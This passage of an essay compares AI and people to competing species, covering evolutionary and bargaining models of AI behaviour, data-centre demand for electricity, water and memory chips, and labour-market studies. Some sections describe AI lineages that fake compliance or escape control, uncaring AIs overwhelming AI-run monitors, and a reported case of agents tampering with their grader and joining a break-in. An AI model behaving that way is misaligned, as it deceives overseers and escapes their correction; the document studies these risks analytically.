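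Exclusion also requires the stronger population to keep growing until the weaker one runs short of resources. Computing power grows only while someone pays for it, so while people are the customers, their spending is one of its limiting resources. An AI population that depended on human spending would shrink if people disappeared, whereas *P. aurelia* did well without *P. caudatum*. This dependence gives people some protection, which would weaken if automated firms came to sell mainly to one another.

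### Would selection favour systems that take resources?

Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, argues that AI systems will evolve to seek power and resources even if most developers try to prevent it. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that later versions resemble earlier ones, and that some variants spread faster than others. AI development meets all three conditions. Traits can pass to later versions without biological reproduction when a developer reuses a successful design or set of training data.

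In Hendrycks's account, competition between firms and between armies drives selection among AI systems. Organisations that hand decisions to AI act faster and more cheaply than those that wait for human approval, so cautious organisations lose ground. An AI told never to break the law has fewer options than one told not to get caught, so it will tend to do slightly worse. A system entangled in a company's daily operations is more likely to survive than one that is easy to switch off. An agent that gathers money and influence can do more for its owner, who then has a reason to use it more.

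Hendrycks calls such behaviour selfish, but means only that it spreads a system's own traits at the expense of others. The system doesn't need to want to survive. The lancet liver fluke, for example, has no intentions, yet it makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal will eat the ant.

Boudry and Friederich, both philosophers, accept that AI development meets the three conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Selection in the wild is blind, whereas people choose AI systems for a purpose, as breeders choose dogs, and can favour docility and obedience. Developers also make large redesigns and borrow improvements from other lineages, which weakens natural selection. They think even a ruthless market is not a blind process, and they compare AI with aviation and nuclear energy, two other risky technologies. But they agree with Hendrycks about AIs that "go feral",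 that is, reproduce without human supervision. If superintelligent systems competed in that way, Boudry and Friederich think the danger to human societies would be grave.

A designed system might still seek resources without having evolved to do so. The argument from instrumental convergence holds that a system can achieve almost any goal more easily if it has more resources and is not switched off. Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) quotes Stuart Russell's summary: "You can't fetch coffee if you're dead." Boudry finds this argument less convincing than the evolutionary one because it relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence relates to motivation.

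Docility also doesn't prevent a population from displacing others. Cattle have no ambition to expand, and farmers have bred them to be manageable. Yet livestock have taken land from wild mammals because people wanted more livestock. Obedient AI could take resources from some people in the same way if its owners kept building more of it. The breeding argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that AI will turn against its makers than to doubt that it will use up what other people need.

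In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry distinguish "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises from an open environment. They worry that AI could move from breeder to ecosystem scenarios. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, they want people to keep complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

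Breeders can select only for what they can observe, however. Lo and Zhao show how this can go wrong with four kinds of AI. One serves itself, one complies with human wishes at a cost of 10% of its growth, one pays 15% to look compliant, and one pays 20% to spread outside human control. People penalise any system they judge to be self-serving, but misjudge 10% of the self-serving and compliant ones. Growth in each case, compared with a self-serving system that nobody penalises, is:

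| Growth lost as a penalty | Self-serving | Compliant | Looks compliant | Escapes control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 30% | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| 90% | 0.19 | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.80 |

A weak penalty favours the self-serving system, and a very heavy one favours the system that only looks compliant, because genuine compliers are sometimes penalised by mistake. The genuinely compliant system wins only when the penalty is between about 12% and 56%. These values are invented, but Lo and Zhao cite real examples of the behaviour. In a 2026 evaluation at OpenAI, roughly 1,200 AI agents devoted much of their activity to understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them. About 700 of them took part in a break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

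### When would helping people help AI to spread?

People and AI could also form a mutualism, in which both populations are better off than they would be alone. In 1863 the novelist Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because they depended on them. Lo and Zhao of MIT ask when natural selection would produce that result.

Even when people depend on AI systems, selection favours helping people only if they give something extra to the systems that help. If an AI lineage helps people become richer, they may buy more of every kind of AI. The lineage's rivals then share the benefit, although it bears the whole burden of helping.

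Instances of an AI lineage share weights and infrastructure, so they also share faults. In September 2026, OpenAI reported running about 10,000 agents at once on a single mathematical problem, and one fault could stop all such agents together. Lo and Zhao suggest that after a breakdown, people might repair helpful systems first. If they do, being helpful improves a lineage's chances of recovering.

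Time in the model passes in cycles of training and deployment, each lasting between three months and a year. In each cycle, a fraction *f* of a lineage's instances help people, and the rest put everything into multiplying. Helping costs an instance a fraction *c* of its growth. In an ordinary cycle, a lineage therefore multiplies by:

m × (1 − fc)

Here *m* is the growth of an instance that never helps. In a fraction *p* of cycles, a failure hits every instance at once. Suppose that people can tell perfectly which instances were helpful and restore only those. Let h_H be the number of successors that people provide for each helpful instance, and h_A the number that the lineage can provide for every instance by repairing itself. After a failure, the lineage multiplies by:

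f × h_H + h_A

Growth compounds, so the lineage that wins in the long run is the one with the highest average logarithm of growth:

p × ln(f × h_H + h_A) + (1 − p) × ln(m × (1 − fc))

Setting the slope of this expression with respect to *f* to zero gives the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours:

f = p/c − (1 − p) × h_A/h_H

If the result is negative, selection favours no help, and if it is above 1, every instance helps. Self-repair can only reduce the share of instances that help, so when restoration is the only reward, that share is at most p/c.

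Take a failure in one cycle out of 50 (p = 0.02) and a cost of 10% (c = 0.1). The share is then at most 0.02/0.1, or 20%. A run of 50 cycles with one failure shows why. Suppose that people provide one successor for each helpful instance and that the lineage can't repair itself. If 100 is the size it would have reached had helping been free and every instance survived the failure, its final size is:

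| Instances that help | Final size |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 10% | 6.1 |
| 20% | 7.4 |
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 100% | 0.6 |

Lineages that never help grow fastest until the failure wipes them out. Always helping lets a lineage survive the failure intact, but reduces its growth by a tenth in each of the other 49 cycles.

Self-repair makes this insurance less valuable. When the lineage's own repair capacity reaches a tenth of human capacity, the helpful share falls from 20% to about 10%. The share reaches zero when the lineage's capacity is about 0.2 times human capacity (0.02/(0.98 × 0.1)), so selection stops favouring help before AI matches people at repairing its systems.

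Human mistakes also reduce the share of instances that help. Even without self-repair, the share falls from 20% to about 15% if people judge instances correctly 95% of the time, and to zero if they are right less than about 86% of the time. Rewards in ordinary cycles increase the share. With perfect judgement and no self-repair, a bonus worth 5% of an instance's normal growth doubles it to 40%, and a bonus of 10% or more fully offsets what an instance loses by helping, so every instance helps.

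The 20% limit also depends on each instance acting independently. If all instances of a lineage acted together, mixing helping and not helping would not protect the lineage. Under Lo and Zhao's formulas, selection in the same example would then favour always helping if self-repair is below about 0.6% of human capacity, and never helping if it is above that. The 20% limit also changes with the length of a cycle. Nobody has measured *p* or *c* for real AI systems, and Lo and Zhao present such thresholds as theoretical conditions, not forecasts.

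### How the incentive can disappear

The conditions that favor helping people may not last, because a lineage can put resources into its own repair capacity instead. In the model, once a unit of resources produces more recovery through self-repair than through helping people, selection switches entirely to self-repair and the helpful share drops to zero at once.

Growth can have the same effect without any new technology. Suppose people can do only a fixed amount of repair work, and self-repair starts at 2% of the human help available to each instance. The helpful share is then about 18%. If the AI population grows tenfold, each instance gets a tenth as much human help, self-repair rises to 20% of that help, and the helpful share falls to 0.4%.

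People may also stop checking which systems deserve repair. Checking takes effort, and people who don't check still benefit from the better behaviour it encourages. In Lo and Zhao's model, they therefore leave more descendants than people who do check, and checking dies out. This is a warning about incentives rather than a prediction about inherited human behaviour, because real societies can pay inspectors or pass laws.

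Some helpful behaviour may also not be enough to keep people alive. Lo and Zhao assume that AI's helpful activity raises human population growth, that its self-directed activity lowers it, and that both effects strengthen as AI becomes more abundant. Suppose that self-repair is a tenth of human capacity, so the helpful share is about 10%, and that AI can outgrow people without their help. If AI's influence has no upper limit, the human population eventually shrinks towards zero unless each unit of helpful activity does people almost nine times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm.

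For this result, Lo and Zhao assume that AI harms people or, in ecological terms, that the two populations compete. The equations include no food, land or energy, and Lo and Zhao acknowledge that they did not derive AI's effect on people from a model of production or resources.

### Why complete dependence protects people

In one version of the model, AI can't repair itself at all, and people's ability to restore it disappears as their numbers approach zero. If self-directed AI causes the human population to shrink, fewer people are left to restore AI instances after the next failure, so the AI population shrinks too. The smaller AI population does less harm, and people can recover. Lo and Zhao prove that the human population cannot dwindle to zero under these conditions.

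In a simulation of this cycle, 20% of the AI was helpful, below the 32% needed for the human population to keep growing once AI became abundant. The human population declined as AI spread. After further failures, the AI population collapsed and the human population recovered, and then AI began to grow again. The AI's full dependence on people did not make it more helpful, but it stopped unhelpful AI from outlasting the people it harmed.

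This result depends on several assumptions. The AI must be completely unable to repair itself, so neither a stock of spare machines nor a few automated repair crews can keep it going. Shared failures must keep occurring, and the harm that AI can do to people must have an upper limit. The human population must also be able to grow without AI, which might not be true of a society that relies on it for food or medicine. Even if the population never reaches zero in the equations, it could still fall to a handful of people, and a real population that small might die out, as some researchers think small groups of Neanderthals did.

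When AI could repair itself in the simulations, chance decided the outcome. In one run, five failures during the first human generation held AI back while the human population and its repair capacity grew, and the helpful share rose above the necessary 32%. In another run from the same starting point, only one failure occurred, AI grew faster, and the human population declined towards zero. People won within ten generations in 52% of 1,000 runs.

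### How independent can AI become before people lose by the exchange?

Mohseni approaches mutualism as a bargain. People and AI divide a single pool of resources, and people receive a share *x*. The AI in the simplest case doesn't care about people at all, so it gives them something only to keep their cooperation. Three quantities decide whether both sides can gain:

- θ (theta) is the AI's independence, the fraction of its productivity that it keeps without human cooperation. It is 0 if the AI can do nothing alone and 1 if people add nothing.
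- x̄ is the smallest share that sustains the human labour, institutions and infrastructure on which the AI relies.
- x_h is the share that leaves people exactly as well off as they were before AI.

If the AI cooperates, it works at full productivity with the remaining share, 1 − x. If it keeps everything for itself, its productivity falls to θ. It therefore gains from exchange only if 1 − x is greater than θ. People gain only if *x* is greater than x_h, and their cooperation is available only if *x* is at least x̄. Some division satisfies all three requirements only when:

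θ < 1 − max(x̄, x_h)

The AI's overall capability doesn't appear in this condition. Making the AI a thousand times as productive multiplies both what it gains from cooperating and what it could get alone by the same factor. Capability matters indirectly, because Mohseni assumes that more capable AI will also be more independent.

Suppose that AI makes resources ten times as productive in human hands. Mohseni measures human welfare by 1 − e^(−sx), where *s* is that productivity. Before AI, people had all the resources (x = 1) at a productivity of 1, so they now need sx_h = 1, which gives x_h = 0.1. A tenth of the resources leaves them as well off as before. If x̄ is 0.05, the larger of the two shares is 0.1, and exchange can benefit both sides only while θ is below 0.9:

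| AI independence (θ) | Most that the AI would give people | Shares that benefit both |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 50% | 10% to 50% |
| 0.85 | 15% | 10% to 15% |
| 0.95 | 5% | None |

In the last row, people who received the full 5% would have a welfare of 0.39, compared with 0.63 before AI, even though each unit of resources would be ten times as productive. Higher productivity lets people live on a smaller share, but it doesn't give an indifferent AI a reason to leave them that share.

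Even when some division would benefit both sides, they may agree on a different one, because a sufficiently powerful bargainer offers only what it must. Suppose people need 10% to match their earlier welfare, but the AI needs them to have only 5%. If they would be even worse off without a deal, they may have to accept 5%. This can happen even when θ is zero. People do no better if several groups can supply the same service, because the groups undercut one another. In one of Mohseni's examples, a small elite that controls an essential input such as computing stays better off than before AI until θ reaches 0.92, while everyone else needs the AI to care about them at a much lower θ.

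Biological partners have become dispensable before. Almost all complex cells contain mitochondria, which supply them with energy, but the single-celled organism *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after acquiring another way to perform one of their functions. Most of the horses and mules in the United States disappeared after tractors and motor vehicles took over their work.

However, the end of mutualism would not necessarily lead to displacement. In Mohseni's model, people become worse off than before AI only if failing to reach a deal makes them lose something they already had. This could happen through war, or if an AI outbids them for land, energy or materials. If the AI could get what it wanted without taking their resources, they would lose a trading partner but keep their earlier standard of living.

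An AI that cares about people might leave them enough resources even when it no longer needs them. But Mohseni also shows how selection could remove that care, which is close to Hendrycks's concern. Suppose that caring AIs leave 10% of their resources to people, that uncaring AIs keep everything, and that each kind grows in proportion to what it keeps. Uncaring AIs spread unless penalties take at least 10% of their resources on average. If monitors catch 80% of them and remove half their resources, the average loss is 40%, and a small group of uncaring AIs soon dies out. But if the monitors come from the same AI population, detection weakens as uncaring AIs spread. In this example, uncaring AIs take over once they make up more than 75% of the population.

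### A model in which coexistence is stable

*A Co-Evolutionary Theory of Human–AI Coexistence* (Chakraborty, 2026) reaches a more hopeful result by giving a central role to governance, which includes monitoring, audits and the ability to reverse decisions. In this theory, people supply AI with data, energy, maintenance and legal permission, and AI supplies prediction, coordination and physical help. Chakraborty proves that the system settles into a single stable state from any starting point if governance and other restraints are strong enough compared with the feedback between people and AI.

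The proof depends heavily on how the model defines change. Chakraborty combines safety, mutual benefit, reversibility and AI development into a score, subtracts conflict, and assumes that society always changes in whichever way raises this score fastest. The theorem shows where such a society would end up, but not that real societies behave this way. Lo and Zhao instead let selection favour whatever makes each population grow, and Mohseni lets each side bargain for itself, so neither model assumes that the parties are trying to coexist.

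Chakraborty's simulations use a simpler version of the model and give less uniform results. With moderate governance, coexistence scored 0.99 out of 1. Without governance it scored 0.32, and AI dominated. Excessive governance prevented domination but also held back useful development, and coexistence scored 0.35. Chakraborty then varied the initial levels of AI development and governance. People and AI coexisted from 52.5% of the starting points, AI dominated from 40.5%, and the other 7% led to outcomes that benefited no one much. These percentages depend on the range of starting points Chakraborty chose, so they are not estimates of real-world odds. AI's initial level of development mattered most. People and AI usually coexisted when it was low or moderate, whatever the initial strength of governance, and AI usually dominated when it was high.

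## Do AI systems and people compete for the same resources now?

Today's AI systems run on chips in data centres, the large buildings where companies train and operate AI models. People need some of the same inputs as those buildings, and others that a machine has no use for:

| Input | What AI systems use it for | What people use it for | Shared? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Running and cooling chips | Heating, lighting, appliances, work | Yes |
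| Land | Data centres, power plants | Homes, farms, workplaces | Yes, in some places |
| Water | Cooling, generating electricity | Drinking, washing, farming | Yes, in some places |
| Chips | Computing and memory | Phones, computers, cars | Yes, especially memory |
| Minerals | Chips, batteries, wiring | The same goods in homes and vehicles | Yes |
| Capital | Building data centres | Homes, businesses, public works | Yes |
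| Food | Nothing | Survival | No |
| Breathable air | Nothing | Survival | No |
| Mild temperatures | Cheaper cooling | Survival and comfort | Partly |
| Housing | Nothing | Shelter | Only its land and materials |
| Income | Paying for machines and power | Paying for nearly everything above | Yes, where AI does paid work |

A shared input causes competition only if it is scarce. When a data centre starts drawing electricity, power companies may generate enough extra that nobody else loses any. If they don't, other customers have to use less or pay more.

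### Does anyone go without electricity?

Data centres, including those that don't run AI, used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025, according to the International Energy Agency's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026). That was 17% more than the year before, but only 1.7% of world demand. The agency expects data centres to use about 950 TWh, or 3% of world demand, by 2030. The energy needed for a single AI task has been falling at least tenfold a year, but people keep giving AI more tasks, including heavier ones such as generating video.

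Data centres use a larger share of electricity in the United States. In *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026) estimate the share at 4.7% in 2024 and project 11.8% for 2030, with a range of 9.5% to 15.3%. All other electricity use would grow by 24% over the same six years, so data centres would account for about a third of the growth. Power companies would have to expand supply fast enough to meet both increases.

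The change has already been larger in Ireland, where data centres' share of metered electricity rose from 5% in 2015 to 23% in 2025, according to a July 2026 report by the CSO, the country's statistics office. Other customers' total use also rose by 8%, so data centres grew on new supply instead of taking electricity that others had been using. But Ireland's population grew by about 16% over the decade, so other customers used less per person. More efficient appliances or higher prices could explain that. Testing for competition would require knowing how much these customers would have used without the data centres, which the meters can't show.

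Supply also takes time to expand. The IEA notes that companies can build a data centre in one to two years, while major power lines and large power plants usually take much longer. *Data-center growth impacts household electricity costs more through wholesale prices* (Zhou, Xia and colleagues, 2026) simulates what would happen in Texas if developers completed all 371 projects they have announced for 2030. The projects total 38.9 gigawatts (GW), nearly half of the state's peak demand in summer 2023. Without new plants or lines, the shortfall would equal 9.5% to 13.4% of the electricity delivered. If companies built both, at a cost of about $4.5 billion a year, the grid could serve everyone.

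The shortfall depended heavily on location. Adding 5 GW of demand at Houston, with no new infrastructure, left 34.5 gigawatt-hours undelivered over a summer season. Adding the same 5 GW at Childress, a small town in the Texas Panhandle with weaker connections to the grid, left more than 500 times as much undelivered. A national percentage is therefore a poor guide to whether a particular data centre takes electricity from its neighbours.

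### What happens to household bills?

Even without a blackout, new demand can hurt households by making electricity more expensive. In the Texas simulation, the 38.9 GW added 1.64 cents per kilowatt-hour to household costs in summer, or about $20 a month for a home that uses 1,200 kilowatt-hours. Higher wholesale prices caused about two-thirds of the increase, and charges for new power lines caused the rest. When developers could build gas plants beside the data centres, the increase fell to 0.92 cents, or about $11 a month.

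Many of the announced data centres may never open, but Zhou and colleagues found that even a quarter of the planned demand would bring 60% of the increase in wholesale costs. Traders seemed less worried. In March 2026, according to the IEA, the prices they had agreed for future electricity in Texas were roughly flat through to 2030, which suggests they expected supply to keep up or doubted that all the data centres would be built.

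Evidence from actual bills comes from PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 eastern states, including Virginia, the country's main data-centre hub. PJM uses auctions to pay power-plant owners for keeping their plants available in a future year. Utility Dive (2026) reported a calculation by PJM's independent market monitor that, between January and July 2026, existing and forecast data centres added $10.48 per megawatt-hour to wholesale costs through these auctions. That was 9% of the total cost of wholesale power, which had risen by 46% in a year. If suppliers passed on the whole amount, a home using 1,000 kilowatt-hours a month would pay about $10 more. The estimate excludes any effect of data centres on the price of the electricity itself or the cost of power lines.

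High prices have been slow to attract new power plants. In its July 2026 auction, PJM agreed to pay $16.4 billion, and the monitor attributed about $6.3 billion of that to data centres (Egan, 2026). New plants accounted for 525 megawatts, roughly half as much as in the auction six months earlier (Fortune, 2026). Existing customers were mostly paying more for plants that already existed. Peak demand in July reached a record 168,200 megawatts.

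Some of the data centres behind these prices haven't been built yet. A species has to be present to eat another's food, but in a market the expectation of a competitor is enough to raise the price. Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Watchdog* (2026) summarises an earlier report by the monitor, in which forecast demand from unbuilt data centres raised auction prices by 61%, while existing or committed ones raised them by 4%. The association has a stake in this, since manufacturers buy the same electricity, but the IEA also warns that PJM's forecasts may count some projects more than once, because developers apply in several places before choosing a site. The IEA lists other causes of the high prices, such as delays in connecting new plants.

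Over a longer period, data centres seem to have made electricity slightly cheaper. Watten, Bistline and Blanford (2026), in *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?*, studied US states from 2015 to 2024 and estimated that each 10% increase in data-centre capacity lowered household prices by about 0.4%. The reason is that much of the cost of a grid is fixed, so a large new customer can reduce everyone else's share. Suppose a grid has fixed costs of $60 million a year and sells 1,000 gigawatt-hours, which cost 4 cents per kilowatt-hour to generate. A data centre then adds 250 gigawatt-hours, and generating costs rise to 4.5 cents because less efficient plants have to run:

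| Situation | Fixed cost per kWh | Generating cost per kWh | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the data centre | 6.0 cents | 4.0 cents | 10.0 cents |
| Data centre uses spare capacity | 4.8 cents | 4.5 cents | 9.3 cents |
| Data centre requires $30 million a year of new equipment | 7.2 cents | 4.5 cents | 11.7 cents |

The finding has weaknesses. Companies may build data centres in states where they expect cheap power, so a simple comparison of states could wrongly suggest that data centres lower prices. To avoid this, Watten and colleagues predicted where data centres would go from the length of highway that a 1947 federal plan had assigned to each state. The prediction was fairly weak by the usual statistical standard, although a test designed for weak predictors still ruled out a price increase. Two of the three researchers work for EPRI, a research institute funded largely by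 electricity companies. The researchers caution that limits on supply could reverse the effect, as seems to have happened in PJM after their data end. Both results make sense if data centres lower bills while a grid has spare capacity and raise them once it runs short.

Part of Moravec's argument, that machine industries would outbid people for energy, is visible today. Chips are the main expense of a data centre and electricity is a small part of the cost, so operators have little reason to use less when the price rises, whereas a poor household may have to. But the price increases measured or simulated so far are about one or two cents per kilowatt-hour, far too small to make electricity unaffordable for most people.

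Regulators can also decide who pays. In January 2027, Virginia will introduce a separate rate for very large customers, with minimum charges and exit fees. Hydro-Québec, a Canadian utility, has proposed charging data centres roughly double what large customers pay now. In the Texas simulation, the increase for households was 1.64 cents when data centres shared the cost of new lines and 1.87 cents when they did not.

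Data centres and other users could also compete less by drawing electricity at different times, as some animals that share a habitat do by feeding at different hours. The IEA calculates that today's electricity systems have room for all the data centres expected by 2035 if these can cut their demand for between 0.1% and 1% of the hours in a year (about nine to 88 hours), when everyone else's demand is highest. Operators could run on batteries or postpone some computing during those hours, but many have contracts with penalties for interruptions.

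### Water, memory chips and capital

Data centres make little difference to total water use in the US. Berkeley Lab estimated in 2024 that US data centres had directly consumed about 66 billion litres in 2023, mostly for cooling, and that the power plants supplying them had consumed about 12 times as much. American farmers took around 160 trillion litres for irrigation in 2015, according to the US Geological Survey, and data centres' direct use in 2023 was equivalent to about 0.04% of that. But people can't easily move water between regions, so a single data centre in a dry valley may compete with its neighbours for water even if the country has plenty.

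Memory chips are the clearest case of people going without something because AI systems use it. AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, and its makers can use the same factories and materials to produce ordinary memory for phones and computers. The IEA expects the shortage of high-bandwidth memory to last until at least the end of 2027. In December 2025, Micron, one of the three largest memory makers, announced that it would stop selling Crucial-brand memory to consumers so it could supply larger customers in faster-growing markets. The following month, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that contract prices for ordinary memory would rise by 55% to 60% in one quarter. Shoppers who put off buying a laptop because of these prices are going without because of demand from data centres, although a laptop is not a necessity. The shortage should ease as manufacturers build more factories,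 but that takes several years.

Few other industries attract as much capital as data centres. The largest technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected that to rise by 75% in 2026. Five of them now invest more than the world spends on producing oil and gas. Their spending on power supply looks small beside that of the whole energy sector, at $0.5 trillion to $1 trillion out of about $18 trillion by 2030, but it is concentrated on a few kinds of equipment. Orders for gas turbines rose by 70% in 2025. Data centres that generate their own electricity avoid competing for grid connections, but they join the same queue for turbines as utilities replacing old power plants. They may need a large share of the turbines, because reliable on-site supply takes 30% to 70% more generating capacity than a data centre uses.

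### What voters thought they were competing for

On November 3, 2026, voters in ten US states decided 41 local measures on data centres. *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026) reported that voters chose restriction in all but one. Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois had seven. Some Ohio towns banned all data centres, and others banned those that use more than 25 megawatts. A community in Wisconsin now requires a public vote on any development that costs more than $450 million. The exception was Harwood, North Dakota, where voters rejected extra reviews for industrial projects.

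Betz (2026) reports in *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* that electricity bills and land use were among the main concerns. Trapnell adds water, noise and the strain on local grids. Voters evidently believed that data centres would take things they needed, or at least make them more expensive. Noise and pollution are a different kind of harm, because they can hurt people without using up anything they want. A vote against a data centre combines both complaints with the wish for local control.

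The results are better evidence of people's fears than of actual scarcity. Campaigners put these measures on the ballot in places where opposition was already strong, so the 40 out of 41 result does not represent national opinion. But concern does extend further. In an October poll by Bowling Green State University, 71% of Ohioans supported a temporary ban on building data centres.

A town that bans a data centre keeps its land and well water, but its residents may still pay more for electricity if the developer builds in the next county, because most of Ohio is on the same regional grid, PJM. The votes also show that people can defend resources politically, which in ecological terms is closer to interference competition than to exploitation competition. Residents have won most of these contests so far.

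### Exposure as a measure of overlap at work

Most adults get food, housing and electricity by selling their labor. If AI could do the same work for less, people might lose access even to resources that AI doesn't use, such as food. Economists have tried to measure this risk by estimating how much of each occupation's work AI could do, which they call exposure.

*GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023) uses one of the best-known definitions of exposure. It divides occupations into tasks and counts a task as exposed if a language model, a system that reads and writes text, could at least halve the time a person needs for it without lowering the quality. About 15% of all US work tasks were exposed to a language model alone. The share rose to between 47% and 56% when the paper also counted software that companies could build around such models. The result depends on what counts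 as exposed, just as the foxes' diet overlap in Bakersfield depended on whether a gopher and a ground squirrel counted as the same food.

Exposure resembles diet overlap in another way. It records what two parties are able to do, without measuring what one does to the other. A translator and an AI system may handle the same documents, but cheaper translation may lead clients to order more of it. Suppose that 100 translators use AI and each document then takes half as much of their time:

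| Documents that clients order | Translators needed |
|---|---|
| Same as before | 50 |
| 50% more | 75 |
| Twice as many | 100 |
| Three times as many | 150 |

The translators' exposure is the same in every row. Whether they lose work depends on how much demand grows and whether clients still want a person involved. Economists have to look at jobs and pay to find out whether exposure predicts displacement.

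### Has exposure predicted lost work?

Displacement should appear early in freelance markets, because clients hire for short jobs and can stop at any time. *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2024) tracks workers on Upwork, a website for freelancers. After ChatGPT appeared in late 2022, the number of jobs that freelancers in exposed fields such as writing got each month fell by about 2% relative to other freelancers, and their monthly earnings fell by about 5%, with no protection for those who had strong records.

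In *Who Is AI Replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) found a larger effect on job advertisements. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding work had fallen 21% relative to posts for work that relies on manual skills. Freelancers' incomes didn't necessarily fall too, since freelancers can move to other kinds of work. But the decline in posts did occur in the kinds of work where exposure to AI predicted it.

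Demand rose for some freelancers whose work was exposed to AI. In *Winners and losers of generative AI* (2025), Teutloff and colleagues grouped freelance jobs by whether AI could replace the skills involved or made them more useful. Demand for replaceable skills, such as writing and translation, fell 20% to 50% below the expected trend, most sharply for short jobs. Demand for people who could build chatbots nearly tripled. Programmers in both groups work closely with AI, so counting only the tasks AI could speed up would not have distinguished them.

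*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) used payroll records from ADP, which processes pay for millions of American workers, to compare employees of different ages in the same occupations. Employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed, after allowing for changes that affected a whole firm. Among software developers of that age, employment had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

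Young workers' employment declined mainly in occupations where people mostly used AI to carry out tasks for them, and held up where people used it to learn or to check and improve their own work. Exposure to AI alone therefore didn't predict where employment fell. Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces textbook knowledge, which new graduates have, more easily than knowledge from experience.

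Other causes may have contributed. Interest rates rose in 2022, and technology companies that had hired heavily during the pandemic cut back at about the same time. The pattern remained when the researchers excluded technology firms, which counts against that explanation, but payroll records can't show why a firm didn't hire someone.

By contrast, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025) found effects close to zero on earnings and hours in Denmark. The study linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records of their pay and hours, and its estimates rule out average effects larger than 1%. Many of the workers used chatbots, which saved them about 3% of their time on average. The data ended in 2024, when AI was much less capable than it is now, so these results are weak evidence about the present.

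In *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025), Gimbel and colleagues at the Yale Budget Lab found no clear disruption in the US labor market as a whole in the 33 months after ChatGPT's release. The mix of occupations was changing only a little faster than it had when computers and the internet spread.

In *Labor market impacts of AI*, Massenkoff and McCrory (2026), economists at the AI company Anthropic, tried to improve the measure of exposure by giving more weight to tasks that people were actually using the company's AI to do. They did this because people still did many tasks that AI could perform in theory. By this measure too, unemployment among highly exposed workers had not risen systematically since late 2022. But the rate at which workers aged 22 to 25 started new jobs in exposed occupations had fallen by about 14%, though this result was only just statistically significant.

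These findings conflict less than they seem to. A firm can reduce its staff by not replacing people who leave, so experienced workers keep their jobs while fewer young ones get in, much like the young reef fish in Warner and Chesson's model. Unemployment figures could miss this change, because a graduate who stays at university or takes a job in a café doesn't count as an unemployed programmer. Averages across all ages would also understate it.

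On this evidence, exposure predicts where work will change fairly well, but it is a poor predictor of who will lose work. It predicted the decline in freelance writing, but it did not distinguish older software developers from younger ones, or people who build chatbots from people whom chatbots replace.

### Who is competing with whom?

Technology companies buy the electricity that AI systems use, and employers decide to give software work that they would once have given to graduates. AI systems don't buy power or apply for jobs themselves, so people are on both sides of these exchanges. When a household in Ohio pays more for electricity, the money goes mainly to the owners of power plants. When a freelance writer loses a client to AI, the client keeps most of the fee and pays a small part of it to an AI company.

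Many people both gain and lose from AI. Someone may use it at work, own shares in a technology company through a pension and pay a higher electricity bill because of a nearby data centre. Whether they gain overall depends on the size of each effect. A 23-year-old programmer without savings has more to lose than a retired shareholder, although both need the same food and housing.

Data centres and people now overlap to a limited extent in their use of electricity, memory chips and, in some places, water and land. The harm so far has mostly been higher prices, and it is greatest where supply can't expand quickly. Overlap at work is potentially more dangerous, because people who lose their income can lose access to everything else. So far it has mainly affected freelancers and young workers in a few occupations.

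Unlike competing animals, people can change the outcome through regulation and taxes, because they make the decisions. A regulator can charge data centres for the power lines they need, and a government can tax the companies' profits to support those who lose work. These measures depend on the machines having an owner who answers to the law, so they would be less effective against AI systems that earned money and bought resources for themselves, with no person able to stop them.

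## Could advanced AI occupy a largely separate niche?

The resource needs of data centres and people overlap only slightly today, and the overlap need not grow as fast as AI does. Similar species can coexist when trade-offs lead them to use different resources, and computers differ from people far more than one finch species differs from another. Computers don't need food, and they work as well beside a desert solar farm as in a fertile valley. People and machines might therefore avoid competing by doing different work or occupying different places.

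### Why a better worker may leave work for others

In *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024), the economics writer Noah Smith argued that most people might keep well-paid jobs even if AI became better than them at everything. His argument relies on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a task if doing it means giving up less than another producer would. Someone can be worse than a rival at every task and still have a comparative advantage in one of them.

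In Smith's example, one unit of computing can either see a patient for an hour, which is worth $1,000, or do electrical engineering worth $2,000. A human doctor's appointment is worth $200. Suppose that an hour of engineering by the same doctor would be worth $20. One unit of computing and one hour of the doctor's time then produce:

| Who does what | AI's output | Doctor's output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
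| AI sees the patient, doctor does engineering | $1,000 | $20 | $1,020 |
| AI does engineering, doctor sees the patient | $2,000 | $200 | $2,200 |
| AI does engineering, doctor does nothing | $2,000 | $0 | $2,000 |

The AI is five times as good as the doctor at medicine and a hundred times as good at engineering. But if it saw the patient, $2,000 worth of engineering would go undone, so it makes sense to leave medicine to the doctor, who can earn up to $200.

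In ecological terms, the doctor has a refuge: AI is the stronger competitor and could take over medicine, but it doesn't because there isn't enough computing power for both medicine and engineering. In Gause's tubes, *P. aurelia* multiplied until *P. caudatum* had nothing left to eat. An AI population that could multiply as freely would move into medicine once it had done all the engineering that anyone would pay for.

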